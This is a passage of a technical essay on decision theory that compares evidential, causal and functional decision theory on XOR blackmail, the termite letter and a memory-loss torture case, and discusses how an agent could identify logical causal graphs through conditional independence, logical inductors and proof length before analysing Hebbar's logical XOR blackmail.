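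Later papers replace the scandal with termites. The agent has heard a rumor that its house has termites, which would cost the agent $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor learns whether the rumor is true. She sends the agent a letter asking for $1,000 if the house has no termites and the agent will pay on receiving the letter, or if the house has termites and the agent won't pay. The case is known as XOR blackmail, after the logical operation "exclusive or", although the predictor doesn't threaten to do anything.

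An EDT agent that has received the letter pays, because it conditions on each act. Given the letter, paying implies that the house has no termites and the agent loses $1,000, while refusing implies that the house has termites and the agent loses $1,000,000.

But paying does nothing about termites. A comparison of the two policies makes the cost plain:

| | House has termites | House has no termites |
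| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy of paying | No letter; loses $1,000,000 | Letter; loses $1,000 |
| Policy of refusing | Letter; loses $1,000,000 | No letter; loses nothing |

If *t* is the probability of termites, the policy of paying costs an extra $1,000 × (1 − *t*) on average. (*Cheating Death in Damascus* charges the payer $1,000 in the left-hand column too, though no letter comes there for it to answer. The verdict is the same.)

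For an agent that pays, the letter is always good news, because it comes only to houses without termites. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that any competent predictor who knows an EDT agent can therefore extract money from it by sending it cleverly constructed good news. In the stock-market version, the AI's expected loss from the possible scandal is $600,000. If it uses EDT, there is also a 99.6% chance that it will pay $100 million to a researcher who has no influence on whether the scandal happened.

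MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) is an exchange in which Soares defends refusing to pay against an anonymous correspondent. The correspondent suspects that the best policy beforehand is never to pay, but that someone who has the letter does best to pay. Soares replies that paying wastes $1,000 no matter what the agent has learned. The agent can't control whether there are termites, only which worlds the letter comes in, so the question is whether it is worth $1,000 to make the letter arrive in the worlds without termites instead of the worlds with them.

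The correspondent also worried that a perfect predictor makes the problem contradictory. An agent that is going to refuse can't be holding the letter in a house without termites, so why should it consider that possibility? Soares answers that the predictor has to consider it. To decide whether to send the letter to a house without termites, she imagines the agent receiving it there and works out what the agent would do. If the agent would refuse, she doesn't send the letter, which makes the imagined situation impossible. Soares suggests that an agent holding the letter should reason as though it did not yet know whether its situation was consistent.

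The problem also arises with an imperfect predictor, as Soares notes. If the prior probability of termites is 50% and the predictor is 99% accurate, an EDT agent that receives the letter expects to lose $11,000 if it pays and $990,000 if it refuses. At 51% accuracy the figures are $491,000 and $510,000, so it still pays. Yet refusing is the better policy at any accuracy. The blackmail case had a break-even point because paying the blackmailer prevents some harm, whereas paying the letter-writer prevents none.

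The "tickle defense", due to the philosopher Ellery Eells, is EDT's standard defense in cases where an act is evidence of something it doesn't influence. It holds that an agent that knows its own motives well enough already has whatever evidence its act would give it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this doesn't help against the letter. The connection between paying and termites exists only because the agent has read the letter, not because of a hidden motive. Similarly, two separate coin tosses are unrelated until an honest witness reports that exactly one came up heads, after which either result settles the other. An EDT agent pays even if it already knows that it will pay. It is safe from paying only if it is already certain that it won't, because it then cannot condition on paying.

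That argument depends on their assumption that the predictor is infallible. If she read only a predisposition that the agent knew about and could act against, this knowledge would screen off the act from the termites, and an EDT agent would refuse.

### What forgetting does to the letter

Hebbar doesn't run the four options on the letter in *Operationalizing FDT*, but their verdicts follow from the logical graph. The action node is "my algorithm pays on receiving the letter". One arrow runs from the termites to the letter, and another path runs from the action node to the letter by way of the prediction. No arrows lead into the action node. With an infallible predictor, the probabilities that the agent uses are as follows, where *t* is again the probability of termites before the letter came and *c* is whatever probability the CDT agent gives to termites after reading it:

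| | Chance of termites, supposing it pays | Chance of termites, supposing it refuses | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain conditioning | 0 | 1 | Pay |
| Cut only | 0 | 1 | Pay |
| Forget only | *t* | *t* | Refuse |
| Cut and forget | *t* | *t* | Refuse |
| CDT, choosing a physical act | *c* | *c* | Refuse |

The path between paying and termites runs along an arrow out of the action node to the letter, then back up to the termites. Cutting removes only arrows into the action node, so it leaves this path intact. The path carries information only while the agent knows about the letter. Once the agent forgets the letter, its policy and the termites are independent, so it has no reason to pay.

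"Cut only" pays and CDT refuses, although both cut without forgetting, because they cut in different places. A CDT agent intervenes on its physical act, which comes after the letter, and erasing the arrows into that act removes every connection between the act and the termites. A "cut only" agent intervenes on its algorithm's output, which the letter depends on. Intervening there lets the agent one-box in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, where CDT fails, but without forgetting, it also makes the agent vulnerable to the letter.

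The CDT agent and the agents that forget refuse to pay for different reasons. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine asking two agents whose houses have termites what would have happened if they had paid. The CDT agent answers that the letter would still have come and the house would still have termites, so an infallible predictor would have made a mistake. The FDT agent answers that the predictor wouldn't have sent the letter.

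The agent has to forget the letter only when deciding whether to pay, and can still use the information in it for other choices. An agent that refuses to pay and receives the letter does have termites, and ought to call an exterminator. The predictor didn't base her decision on whether the agent would call one, so the letter is not downstream of *that* choice.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* treats the letter as a fatal problem for EDT and attributes this to EDT's counting correlations that involve no influence. Cutting such correlations, as CDT and FDT do, is unnecessary here, because an agent using "forget only" refuses to pay even though this evidential method leaves every upstream link in place. The letter is a good reason not to rely on an observation that depends on one's own policy, but it is no reason to prefer "cut and forget" to "forget only". According to Hebbar, those two methods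 disagree when the agent learns the same either-or fact by proving it instead of from a letter.

### Paying to make bad news less bad

In the letter and transparent-box cases, an EDT agent would pay to avoid information. It would pay up to $1,000 × (1 − *t*) to stop the letter from reaching it, because it foresees how it would respond. In 1981 David Lewis accused EDT of telling people to arrange for good news instead of good outcomes, and compared its followers to ostriches. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) think that Lewis was right but that Newcomb's problem was the wrong example, because FDT also recommends one-boxing there without managing any news. They also aren't much troubled by an agent that pays to stay ignorant so that its later self won't choose badly, and they want a case in which no later choice is at stake.

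In their example, a cruel organization holds a man called John prisoner. His captors toss a fair coin in private, and will release him if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. Before he learns which, he watches a light in each of two rounds. After heads, the light is green with probability 90% and red with probability 10%. After tails, these probabilities are reversed. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to ensure that any later light will also be red. His captors then erase his memory. He is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red. He is now looking at a red light and doesn't know which round it is.

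If John doesn't pay, his chance of torture after seeing a red light is 90%. If he is someone who pays, he sees red more often however the coin landed, because a red light in the first round guarantees another in the second. Each red light is then weaker evidence of tails, so his chance of torture after seeing one is lower, about 86.7% in one version of the case. An EDT agent that cares far more about torture than about a dollar therefore pays. But paying has no effect on the coin, and the captors torture people who pay exactly as often as people who don't.

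The 86.7% figure depends on how John should reason about seeing a light *now* when he might see the same thing twice. Some philosophers accept the "Relevance Limiting Thesis", which in this case implies that he learns only that he sees red at least once. The chance of torture is then about 84% whether he pays or not, and an EDT agent keeps its dollar. Most philosophers reject the thesis, but Isaacs and Levinstein also make it irrelevant by adding a second coin, which determines whether the first light is bright and the second dim, or the reverse. John then never has the same experience twice, and the figures are 86.7% and 90% on all the major views. For readers who think that an agent with memory loss isn't fully rational, Isaacs and Levinstein suggest replacing the second round with a twin who is certain to make the same choice.

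They compare John's choice to a service that warns customers the day before a migraine. For an extra fee, the company will also send false warnings at random, so that each warning is less alarming. An EDT agent wouldn't buy this for the future, because its risk of migraines would be the same. But on receiving a warning, it would be pleased to learn that it had already bought the false warnings. Similarly, paying now gives John evidence that he may have paid in an earlier round, which would make the red light less alarming.

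Isaacs and Levinstein think the termite letter supports the same charge less strongly. The letter needs an exotic predictor, whereas John only has to predict himself, and he even tampers with the signal to get better news. Evidentialists like to ask why people who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem aren't rich, and Isaacs and Levinstein turn this argument against EDT. Here, EDT agents suffer as much torture as anyone else and have less money. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, doubts that such comparisons show much, since for almost any two theories someone can find cases in which one does better on average. The paper also describes a series of choices in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT.

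Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, had already answered Lewis's general charge in 2021. As Isaacs and Levinstein report, Ahmed distinguishes several meanings of "ostrich-like" and prefers to reserve the word for a theory that tells people to manipulate their beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill that makes everything seem wonderful. EDT doesn't recommend taking the pill. Isaacs and Levinstein agree about the pill, but think John's payment is a mistake whatever one calls it. An evidentialist could also require an agent to choose only acts that still look best once it expects to perform them. Isaacs and Levinstein accept that this would plausibly stop John from paying, but object that the requirement sometimes rules out every available act.

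Their target is classic EDT, which is "plain conditioning", but an evidentialist can also avoid paying by forgetting first. Whether John sees red in the second round depends partly on whether he pays in the first, so seeing red is downstream of his action node. Once he forgets it, the chance of torture is 50% whether or not his algorithm pays, so paying only costs him money. Cutting makes no difference because no arrows lead into his action node. John therefore keeps his dollar if he uses "forget only" or "cut and forget", and pays if he uses "plain conditioning" or "cut only".

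## Facts of arithmetic: drawing the arrows and forgetting what is known

In the cases so far, the graph was given. We were told, for example, that the driver's verdict depends on the passenger's algorithm. The agent could also forget what it had seen just by dropping the observation. Outside a thought experiment, an agent that uses "cut and forget" or "forget only" has to work out which logical facts depend on its choice, and then find a way to forget one of them.

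Hebbar's *Operationalizing FDT* uses an example from arithmetic. A positive power of 3 and a positive power of 5 differ by 2 in exactly two cases: 3 and 5, and 27 and 25. Intuitively, there are two cases partly because equations such as 3³ − 5² = 2 hold, and not the other way round. Hebbar thinks this one-way relation is real and calls it logical causality.

It is hard to say what the relation is. Neither fact came first and neither could have been false, so nobody can change one to see what happens to the other. Deduction doesn't help either, because in standard logic a false statement implies everything (the "principle of explosion"). Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, give the example of P = NP, roughly the claim that computers can quickly solve any problem whose solutions they can quickly check. It is easy to imagine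 how the encryption that protects the internet would fail if P equaled NP, and this would still seem right after a proof that P and NP differ. But given that proof, "if P = NP, encryption is perfectly safe" would be just as valid formally.

This can lead to a bad decision. Soares and Fallenstein describe a procedure that searches for proofs that an act leads to an outcome, starting with the best outcome. Suppose it analyzes an algorithm that always outputs "low", where "low", "medium" and "high" yield 1, 2 and 3. The algorithm provably never outputs "medium", so the procedure can prove that if the algorithm outputs "medium", it gets 3. The procedure may then recommend "medium". It avoids this error when it analyzes itself, but Soares and Fallenstein are unsure whether implication is the right basis for these counterfactuals.

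### Reading the arrows off probabilities

Hebbar proposes to define logical causality by conditional independence, as statisticians do for ordinary causal graphs. Two facts are independent if learning one leaves the probability of the other unchanged, so that P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B). A graph implies which facts are independent, and when. If the arrows run A → C → B, or A ← C → B, then A and B are dependent until you learn C, which screens them off. If they run A → C ← B, then A and B are independent until you learn C, which connects them, as the letter connected paying with termites. An agent that is unsure about all the facts involved can therefore guess a graph, check it against its own probabilities, and revise it until they match.

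Sometimes several graphs match. For example, A → B and B → A both predict only that A and B are related. Hebbar calls this the biggest obstacle to the proposal, but expects that in a realistically rich graph, some third fact will usually show which way the arrow points.

*A simple rule for causation*, a post from February 2026, explains that if some X is related to A but independent of B, then A is not upstream of B. This is because if arrows did lead from A to B, anything related to A would also be related to B.

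If rain causes someone to carry an umbrella, everything correlated with rain should also be correlated with carrying the umbrella. The reverse claim, that carrying an umbrella causes rain, fails this test because laziness makes a person less likely to carry an umbrella but is not correlated with rain.

One such X is enough to refute a causal claim, but to support the claim, you have to look hard for such an X and fail to find one. Even then, A and B might only share a cause. Suppose A and B are related, and a third variable is related to at least one of them. Barring coincidences, there are six possible patterns of dependence among the three. One pattern rules out "A causes B", another rules out "B causes A", and none rules out "they only have a common cause".

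The rule gives the intuitive direction in the arithmetic example. For someone who has not yet worked out any of the powers, whether two powers above a million are 2 apart bears on the number of cases, but not on whether 3³ − 5² = 2. So the number of cases is not upstream of the equation. The rule also works for Newcomb's problem. Whether the predictor could get a million dollars bears on what is in box B, but not on what the agent's algorithm outputs, so the contents of the box are not upstream of the algorithm.

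The post gives two exceptions, the first of which is control systems such as thermostats. A thermostat's output voltage now (A) affects the temperature of the room later (B), and the temperature now (X) is related to the voltage because the thermostat responds to it. A cold room tends to stay cold, but it also makes the thermostat heat more. If the thermostat works perfectly, these two influences cancel exactly, and the later temperature depends only on the setting. X is then related to A but independent of B, so the rule wrongly implies that the voltage has no effect on the later temperature. An exact cancellation would have probability zero if the strengths of the influences were random, but an engineer can arrange one on purpose.

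I expect this exception to matter more for logical facts than for weather. One logical fact often settles another, so there may be no strength of influence to vary at random. TsviBT (2016), in *Speculations on information under logical uncertainty*, considers two hard, unrelated computations that each output 0 or 1, and a third that outputs 1 if exactly one of them does. If each of the first two has a 50% chance of outputting 1, then under ordinary probability, learning one result doesn't change the probability of the third, even though the third depends on it. TsviBT suggests that a good reasoner would still benefit, because it could now spend all its effort on guessing the other computation, and might become 80% confident about the third. Whether an arrow shows up would then depend on how the reasoner spends its time.

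Garrabrant also thinks that Pearl's framework works poorly for deterministic relations, and has developed an alternative, "finite factored sets", partly for this reason. *Qualitative Mechanism Independence* (2025) keeps the graphs but gives them a new interpretation that covers deterministic relations and graphs whose arrows form loops.

The second exception occurs when A shares all its causes with B. Everything related to A is then also related to B, so under the rule, A appears to be upstream of B even if it isn't. To correct the mistake, you would need something that influences A but not B, or at least a trace of such an influence.

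Mistakes about the direction of arrows are a greater risk for "cut and forget" than for "forget only". An agent that uses "forget only" needs the arrows to tell which of the facts it has already learned are downstream of its choice. It then conditions, which requires only probabilities. An agent that also cuts needs to know the direction of the arrows to facts it hasn't learned. Suppose that in the ordinary Newcomb's problem an agent wrongly draws the arrow from the contents of the opaque box to its algorithm. As with the predictor who was a good psychologist, the agent still one-boxes if it uses "forget only", but takes both boxes if it uses "cut and forget". This gives some reason to prefer "forget only", at least for an agent that has little confidence in its graph.

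### Why a known fact seems to depend on nothing

If the agent is certain of A, then P(A) = 1, so for any B at all

`P(A and B) = P(B) = P(A) × P(B)`

which is the definition of independence. Once the agent has worked out that 3³ − 5² = 2, its probabilities show no connection between the equation and anything else. An agent that knows whether it is raining today can look at other days, but there are no other instances of the equation to look at. TsviBT makes the same point about reasoners in general: one that is powerful enough to compute an answer will find that nothing else is informative about it.

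This is awkward because an agent forgets only what it already knows. The traveler at the cash machine needs an arrow from its algorithm to its rescue, but it is already certain of the rescue. It has to return to its earlier uncertainty about the rescue without forgetting how the rescue depended on its algorithm. Hebbar suggests three ways to do this.

The agent could rewind its model of the world to a time before it knew the fact, or delete the arguments that convinced it. Hebbar has no specific method in mind but thinks that crude ones might work in practice. Rewinding would also erase everything else the agent has learned since, including what it knows about the predictor, which it may need to draw the graph. Deleting arguments is more selective, but the agent then has to know which of its beliefs rest on them, and that is already a kind of dependency graph.

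TsviBT points out another difficulty. The more an agent knows, the longer it needs to take all of it into account when considering a question. In that time, it may compute the answer. So there might be no moment when the agent understands the connection between two facts but doesn't yet know the facts themselves.

Hebbar's second suggestion makes rewinding more precise by using a *logical inductor*, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI devised it in 2016. It works like a betting market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and the share's price serves as the statement's probability. Simple programs trade the shares, and the algorithm sets prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If two equivalent statements kept different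 prices, a trader could keep buying the cheaper one and selling the more expensive one, so their prices have to converge over time. Prices also come to reflect patterns, so a statement may get a high probability long before anyone proves it. To forget a fact, the agent would use the prices from an earlier stage.

This at least gives "before I knew" an exact meaning. But the agent has to suppose acts it will not perform, and *Counterfactual Induction* explains why the prices are unreliable for such acts. A logical inductor learns to give false statements very low probabilities, often well before it can disprove them. Traders can then distort probabilities conditional on those statements at almost no cost, so there are no good guarantees about these conditional probabilities. If the inductor already expects the agent to pay, its probabilities conditional on refusal may be worthless. The agent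 could use a stage early enough for both acts to seem likely, but that would also discard much of what the market had learned about predictors.

### Comparing proofs

Hebbar's remaining suggestion avoids artificial ignorance altogether. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of symbols, K, is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. The *algorithmic mutual information* of two strings is

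`I(X : Y) = K(X) + K(Y) − K(X, Y)`

or the length saved by describing them together. Hebbar applies the same idea to proofs. If L is the length of the shortest proof of a statement, then A and B are dependent when

`L(A and B) < L(A) + L(B)`

Suppose two theorems have 100-line proofs, and both proofs need the same 40-line lemma. A joint proof has to include the lemma only once, so it takes 160 lines instead of 200. This saving makes the theorems count as dependent, even if the agent is already certain of both.

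This idea has a precedent in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition* (Janzing and Schölkopf, 2008), which uses algorithmic mutual information to draw causal graphs for single objects, without probabilities or repeated samples. If two texts are very similar, for example, one author may have copied from the other, or both may have copied from a third. The paper's condition for a causal graph is that, given the shortest description of an object's direct causes, the object shares no further information with anything it doesn't influence. The paper applies this condition to descriptions of objects and observations in the real world, so extending it to theorems is a further step.

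Some of the limits carry over. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, so Janzing and Schölkopf suggest computable substitutes. They also warn that shared material indicates a causal link only if it isn't so obvious that two people could come up with it separately. Proofs share a lot of obvious material, such as axioms and definitions. Mutual information is also the same in both directions, so the condition narrows the possibilities only to a set of equivalent graphs, as *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect* (2021) notes. To choose among them, Janzing and Schölkopf prefer the graph that gives the simplest account of how each thing depends on its causes. Hebbar would presumably rely on third facts, as in the simple rule.

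A commenter on Hebbar's post raised another problem. The proposal seemed to capture only positive dependence, but in probability theory A can also make B *less* likely, so that P(A and B) is smaller than P(A) × P(B). The reply was that having a proof of A can't make B harder to prove, because a proof of A followed by a proof of B is, give or take a few symbols, a proof of both.

That is correct about proofs, but I don't think it resolves the worry. Suppose A and B are both true, and A is evidence against B. Learning A should make an uncertain reasoner less confident of B, but it may not shorten the proof of B. A and B would then count as independent under the measure, and the graph would lack an arrow.

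Heuristic arguments might do better, and Hebbar wants to use them anyway, because people often become confident of mathematical claims without proof. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, study arguments that treat two things as independent until someone points out a connection. A random number up to N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, there would be about N/(ln N)² such pairs up to N. But if x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which makes it twice as likely to be prime. This and the other known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%. The same method predicts as many pairs of primes x and x + 1, until one notices that one of the two numbers must be even. So these arguments can reveal negative dependence, which shared proof length misses.

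Christiano and colleagues want a "heuristic estimator", a program that takes a statement and a set of arguments and returns a best guess. Such a program would also help with rewinding. Because the arguments are a separate input, an agent could forget a fact by leaving out the arguments that establish it while keeping those that connect it to other facts. But Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have, such as not changing its answer when someone repeats an argument, and they knew of no estimator with all six. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) continues the search and reports little other work on formalizing such estimates. Hebbar's measure for heuristic arguments therefore still lacks a definition.

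Proof length has also failed at a closely related task. Researchers at a MIRI workshop conjectured that if "A implies B" has a much shorter proof than "A implies not-B", then B is what would happen if A were true. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an agent with two possible acts. Act 2 yields 5. Act 1 yields 10 if Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, is consistent, and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes act 1 only if Peano arithmetic proves that doing so would yield 10.

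Peano arithmetic proves that if the agent takes act 1, it gets 0. It can't prove that the agent gets 10, even though it seems obvious that act 1 would pay 10, since Peano arithmetic is consistent. The proof starts by assuming that the agent takes act 1 and gets something other than 0. Since the agent took act 1, its search for a proof must have succeeded. This and the payoff imply that the axioms together with the assumption prove their own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent theory can do that, so the assumption is false.

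One step in this proof goes backward, from the agent's act to the successful search that caused it. In a causal graph, that is a back-door path, which cutting is meant to close. The post concludes that logic still lacks a good equivalent of erasing arrows. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* reports that a revised version of the conjecture also failed. Neither result refutes Hebbar's measure, which only has to detect that two facts are related. But an agent that uses "cut and forget" can't use the shortest proof to determine what to cut.

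*Counterfactual Induction* builds a market on proof lengths anyway, to get definite answers about impossible worlds. But these answers are not probabilities, because the value of "one of these mutually exclusive events happens" can be less than the sum of the events' separate values. The usual expected utility formula assumes the two are equal, so an agent couldn't simply put these values into it.

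### Doing without the arrows

Chris Leong's *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* approaches forgetting without first asking which facts cause which. It treats a logical counterfactual as being about what the agent knows rather than how the world would change. The agent should consider only complete, consistent ways the world might be. If what it knows leaves only one possible act, it has to erase information until there is more than one.

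With transparent boxes and a perfect predictor, an agent that sees the million must be a one-boxer. Leong has the agent erase everything that reveals its decision, including the fact that it saw the money. Two consistent stories remain. In one, a one-boxer sees a million dollars and takes it. In the other, a two-boxer sees an empty box and leaves with $1,000. The first is better, so the agent should one-box.

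Leong's method resembles "forget only" in that it never cuts the choice off from its past, so a different choice comes with a different earlier self and a different prediction. But Hebbar's agent forgets what is downstream of its choice, while Leong's erases whatever settles the choice, upstream or downstream, and so doesn't need to find the arrows. Leong's rule is less helpful if the predictor is 99% accurate. Seeing a full box is then consistent with either act, so the rule doesn't require the agent to erase that observation, and an agent that followed the rule strictly would take both boxes.

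Leong also gives an example of erasing too much. Suppose that after one-boxing, the agent can choose between $1,000 and $2,000, and after two-boxing, between nothing and $10 million. If it erases everything about how it makes decisions, including the fact that it prefers more money, it can't tell what either act would lead to. Leong solves this by evaluating a policy for all three decisions at once. The general method is still informal, and Leong leaves open the question of when there is suitable information to erase.

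In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek argues that most agents don't need counterpossibles, which are conditionals whose "if" part could not be true. An agent that doesn't know which algorithm it runs can ask what would happen if *its algorithm, whichever that is*, chose to pay. That supposition might be true, since the agent might run an algorithm that pays. Only an agent that is certain of its own algorithm has to imagine a particular mathematical function giving an output it doesn't give. Kocurek thinks humans rarely have this certainty, but artificial agents that can read their own source code may.

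For those agents, Kocurek suggests treating an impossible supposition as a temporary change in what the words mean, though the context determines which changes are reasonable. Kocurek also doubts that one graph would suit every purpose, and thinks artificial agents might learn by trial and error which graphs serve them best. Even an agent that doesn't know its algorithm would need to know which predictions vary with it.

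Two recent formal proposals are less directly relevant. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) gives axioms for counterfactuals that don't start from a causal model, so in principle they don't require arrows. But an agent would still have to decide how likely various outcomes would be if its algorithm did something else. *Formalising Propositional Information via Implication Hypergraphs* (2025) measures how much information a proposition carries, mainly for use in mathematics. Its measure is based on implication, and the counterexample about Peano arithmetic shows that implications can point in the opposite direction from the arrows.

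Yudkowsky and Soares called finding the graph perhaps the largest open problem for FDT, and weren't sure it could be done satisfactorily within Pearl's framework. They consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if some conjecture were false, even when its falsehood may turn out to be contradictory. And an agent only needs to answer questions such as how this predictor's verdict would differ if the agent's algorithm had a different output. It doesn't need a theory of every impossible supposition. People are fairly good at answering such questions, and Hebbar's procedure relies on the same ability, since it begins with an intuitive guess at the graph.

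## Logical XOR blackmail: where the two options part

"Cut and forget" and "forget only" give the same answer in the termite letter problem. Hebbar's *Operationalizing FDT* replaces the letter with a proof. Very early in life, before you had heard of updatelessness, you proved that either you will die soon or you will burn $10, but not both. You also find that burning the money is not upstream of dying, and you must decide whether to burn it.

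According to Hebbar, an agent that uses "forget only" burns the $10, and one that uses "cut and forget" keeps it. Hebbar calls the case logical because the agent reached the either-or statement by reasoning alone, with nobody threatening it and no predictor choosing what to tell it.

Hebbar gives these verdicts without a graph or any numbers. This report adds both graphs below and the objections based on them.

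### A shared cause, or a statement about both

Suppose a mathematical fact determines both what the agent does and whether it dies. The agent burns the money and lives if the fact holds, and keeps the money and dies if it doesn't. Arrows run from the fact to the action node and to dying, but no arrow connects burning with dying. The agent thinks the fact has a 40% chance of holding and values its life at $1,000,000. Nothing it has learned is downstream of its choice, so it has nothing to forget.

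```
Forget only
burn:  0 × −$1,000,000 − $10    = −$10
keep:  1 × −$1,000,000          = −$1,000,000

Cut and forget
burn:  0.6 × −$1,000,000 − $10  = −$600,010
keep:  0.6 × −$1,000,000        = −$600,000
```

Under "forget only", burning the money is evidence that the fact holds, so the agent burns it. Under "cut and forget", the agent erases the arrow from the fact to its action. Its chance of death then stays at 60% whatever it does, so it keeps the $10 and, as Hebbar says, the two options disagree. But the agent that cuts gets its figures by assigning a 60% chance of dying if it burns the money and a 40% chance of living if it keeps it, even though it has proved that neither combination can happen.

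The proof can also enter the graph as a separate node for the logical fact "exactly one of these will happen." Whether that is true depends on whether the agent burns the money and on whether it dies, so the node has an arrow from each. Suppose that nothing else connects burning with dying, and that before the proof the agent put its chance of dying soon at 1%.

Once the agent knows the statement, burning implies survival. For an agent that hardly ever burns money, the proof is dreadful news. If it had put its chance of burning the $10 at one in a million, the proof raises its chance of death from 1% to 99.99%. But the statement is downstream of the action node, so an agent using either of our two options forgets it. The chance of death goes back to 1%, whichever act the agent supposes:

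```
burn:  0.01 × −$1,000,000 − $10  = −$10,010
keep:  0.01 × −$1,000,000        = −$10,000
```

Both options now keep the money, and cutting is idle because nothing leads into the action node. With all four options, the pattern is:

| | A shared cause settles both | The statement is a node downstream of both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain conditioning | Burn | Burn |
| Cut only | Keep | Burn |
| Forget only | Burn | Keep |
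| Cut and forget | Keep | Keep |

"Cut and forget" is the only option that avoids burning the money on both graphs, which someone who is sure that burning it is a mistake might count in its favor. But an agent might represent its proof as neither an arrow nor a node. Since the statement it proved is a theorem, the agent could require everything it supposes to be consistent with that statement. It could then never suppose that it burns the money and dies, and it would burn the money under all four options.

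So the verdict depends on how the agent represents what it proved. Hebbar doesn't specify this when describing the case, saying only that the agent has a proof and that one arrow is missing.

### What the agent could have known before the proof

Hebbar's agent *finds* that burning the money is not upstream of dying. To find this under Hebbar's definition of logical causality, it would have to check whether its probabilities from before the proof already linked burning and dying.

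Suppose the agent burns the money in exactly the cases where it lives. It then can't tell a shared cause from influence. To show that burning doesn't influence dying, the simple rule requires something that is related to burning but not to dying. The agent might try its fondness for bonfires, which makes it more likely to burn money. But this fondness makes survival more likely by the same amount, as does anything else that makes burning more likely. *A simple rule for causation* explains that the disproof always comes from a cause of the first thing that is unrelated to the second, or from an effect of such a cause. Under a perfect link, no such cause exists, so the rule fits "burning prevents death" and "dying prevents burning" equally well.

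An agent in this position might reasonably draw an arrow from burning to dying. Dying is then downstream of its choice, so the agent burns the money under both options. "Cut and forget" recommends keeping the $10 only if the agent's arrows already point the right way, which the agent can't determine from its own probabilities.

Comparing proof lengths instead has the same problem. Suppose the agent will burn the money, the shortest proof of this takes 100 lines, and the either-or proof takes 50. Combining the two proves in 150 lines that the agent lives. If survival has no shorter proof, proving both facts takes 150 lines together, instead of 250 separately. They therefore count as dependent, but the saving doesn't show which depends on which.

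Now suppose burning and dying were unrelated before the proof. Only the either-or statement connects them, and its truth depends on the agent's choice. In this second graph, an agent that uses "forget only" drops the statement and has no reason to pay.

That leaves a link that was already there but imperfect. Suppose that the shared cause has a 50% chance of holding. If it holds, the agent lives and is 90% likely to burn the money. If it doesn't, the agent dies and is 10% likely to burn the money. The chance of death is then 10% given burning and 90% given keeping:

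```
Forget only
burn:  0.1 × −$1,000,000 − $10  = −$100,010
keep:  0.9 × −$1,000,000        = −$900,000

Cut and forget
burn:  0.5 × −$1,000,000 − $10  = −$500,010
keep:  0.5 × −$1,000,000        = −$500,000
```

The two options disagree here, and the agent can also work out the graph. Something other than the shared cause, such as the agent's mood, sometimes tips it towards burning the money without affecting whether it dies, which shows that burning is not upstream of dying. Even a very weak link between keeping the money and dying can be enough to make an agent using "forget only" burn the $10. It does so whenever keeping the money goes with an extra chance of death above one in 100,000.

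But the proof no longer affects the choice, because the agent forgets it, so an agent that had never proved anything would face the same choice. This is the smoking lesion, an older problem in which a hidden condition causes both an act and an illness. The proof was supposed to add something to that problem, but it is hard to say what it adds once the agent has to draw its own graph.

Reuben Stern, a philosopher at Duke University, discusses two similar challenges to decision theories based on interventions. The first is that an agent may have evidence about something it regards as downstream of its own intervention. The second is that an agent can rationally regard two things as causally independent while treating each as evidence about the other. The second challenge is a problem for Hebbar's definition, which derives the arrows from the agent's own probabilities.

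Stern answers both with a stricter idea of choice, on which existing chances neither compel nor incline someone who is making a real choice. Stern applies this condition to chances rather than theorems. If it also applied to mathematical facts, an agent would not be choosing when a prior fact had settled its act, which would rule out the first graph. But mathematics settles the output of every deterministic algorithm, so no such algorithm could make a real choice, and a defender of FDT could hardly accept the condition in that form.

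### Could anyone be in this position?

The first of several resolutions Hebbar lists is to deny that the case can arise. Hebbar thinks that EDT and FDT agents should never update on observations, to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Such an agent would have to deduce the either-or statement instead of learning it from a letter. Hebbar finds it hard to imagine how it could do so unless burning the money really were connected to dying.

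The obvious way to prove that exactly one of two things is true is to prove one and refute the other. An agent that did so would already have proved whether it will burn the money, so it couldn't condition on doing otherwise. A proof that settles neither one individually has to rely on some connection between them. If neither burning nor dying influences the other, that connection is a shared cause, which has to operate through the agent's own reasoning about whether to burn the money.

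However, one can construct a proof that needs neither an observation nor any such connection. Suppose a program searches for a proof of the either-or statement, burns $10 if it finds one, and can also prove that it will live. Then the statement is true exactly if the program burns the money, and the program burns the money exactly if the statement has a proof. So if the statement has a proof, it is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this conditional can also prove the statement itself. Given enough time, the program finds the proof and burns $10, although it was never in danger.

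A program that keeps its money no matter what it proves finds a proof of the statement only if it can prove that it will die. So whether a program finds the proof depends partly on how it would respond, as with the termite letter, although here nobody sends anything. This case belongs with the second graph, and an agent that forgets the statement keeps its $10. It is not much of a dilemma, though, because the argument relies on the program living, so a program that understood its own proof could infer that it was in no danger.

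Even if the case is impossible, it may still be a fair test. In a footnote, Hebbar describes the view that judgments about which choice is correct shouldn't depend on whether a conceivable scenario turns out to be impossible. Defenders of FDT have particular reason to take this view seriously, because their own theory relies on impossible suppositions. They can't easily dismiss a problem just because it contains an unnoticed contradiction.

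But even an impossible case has to be clear enough to have an answer. The bigger problem with logical XOR blackmail may be that its description leaves open which graph the agent is in, rather than that it can't happen. Philosophers who agree to suppose the case could then still disagree about what they are supposing.

### Paying for evidential reasons

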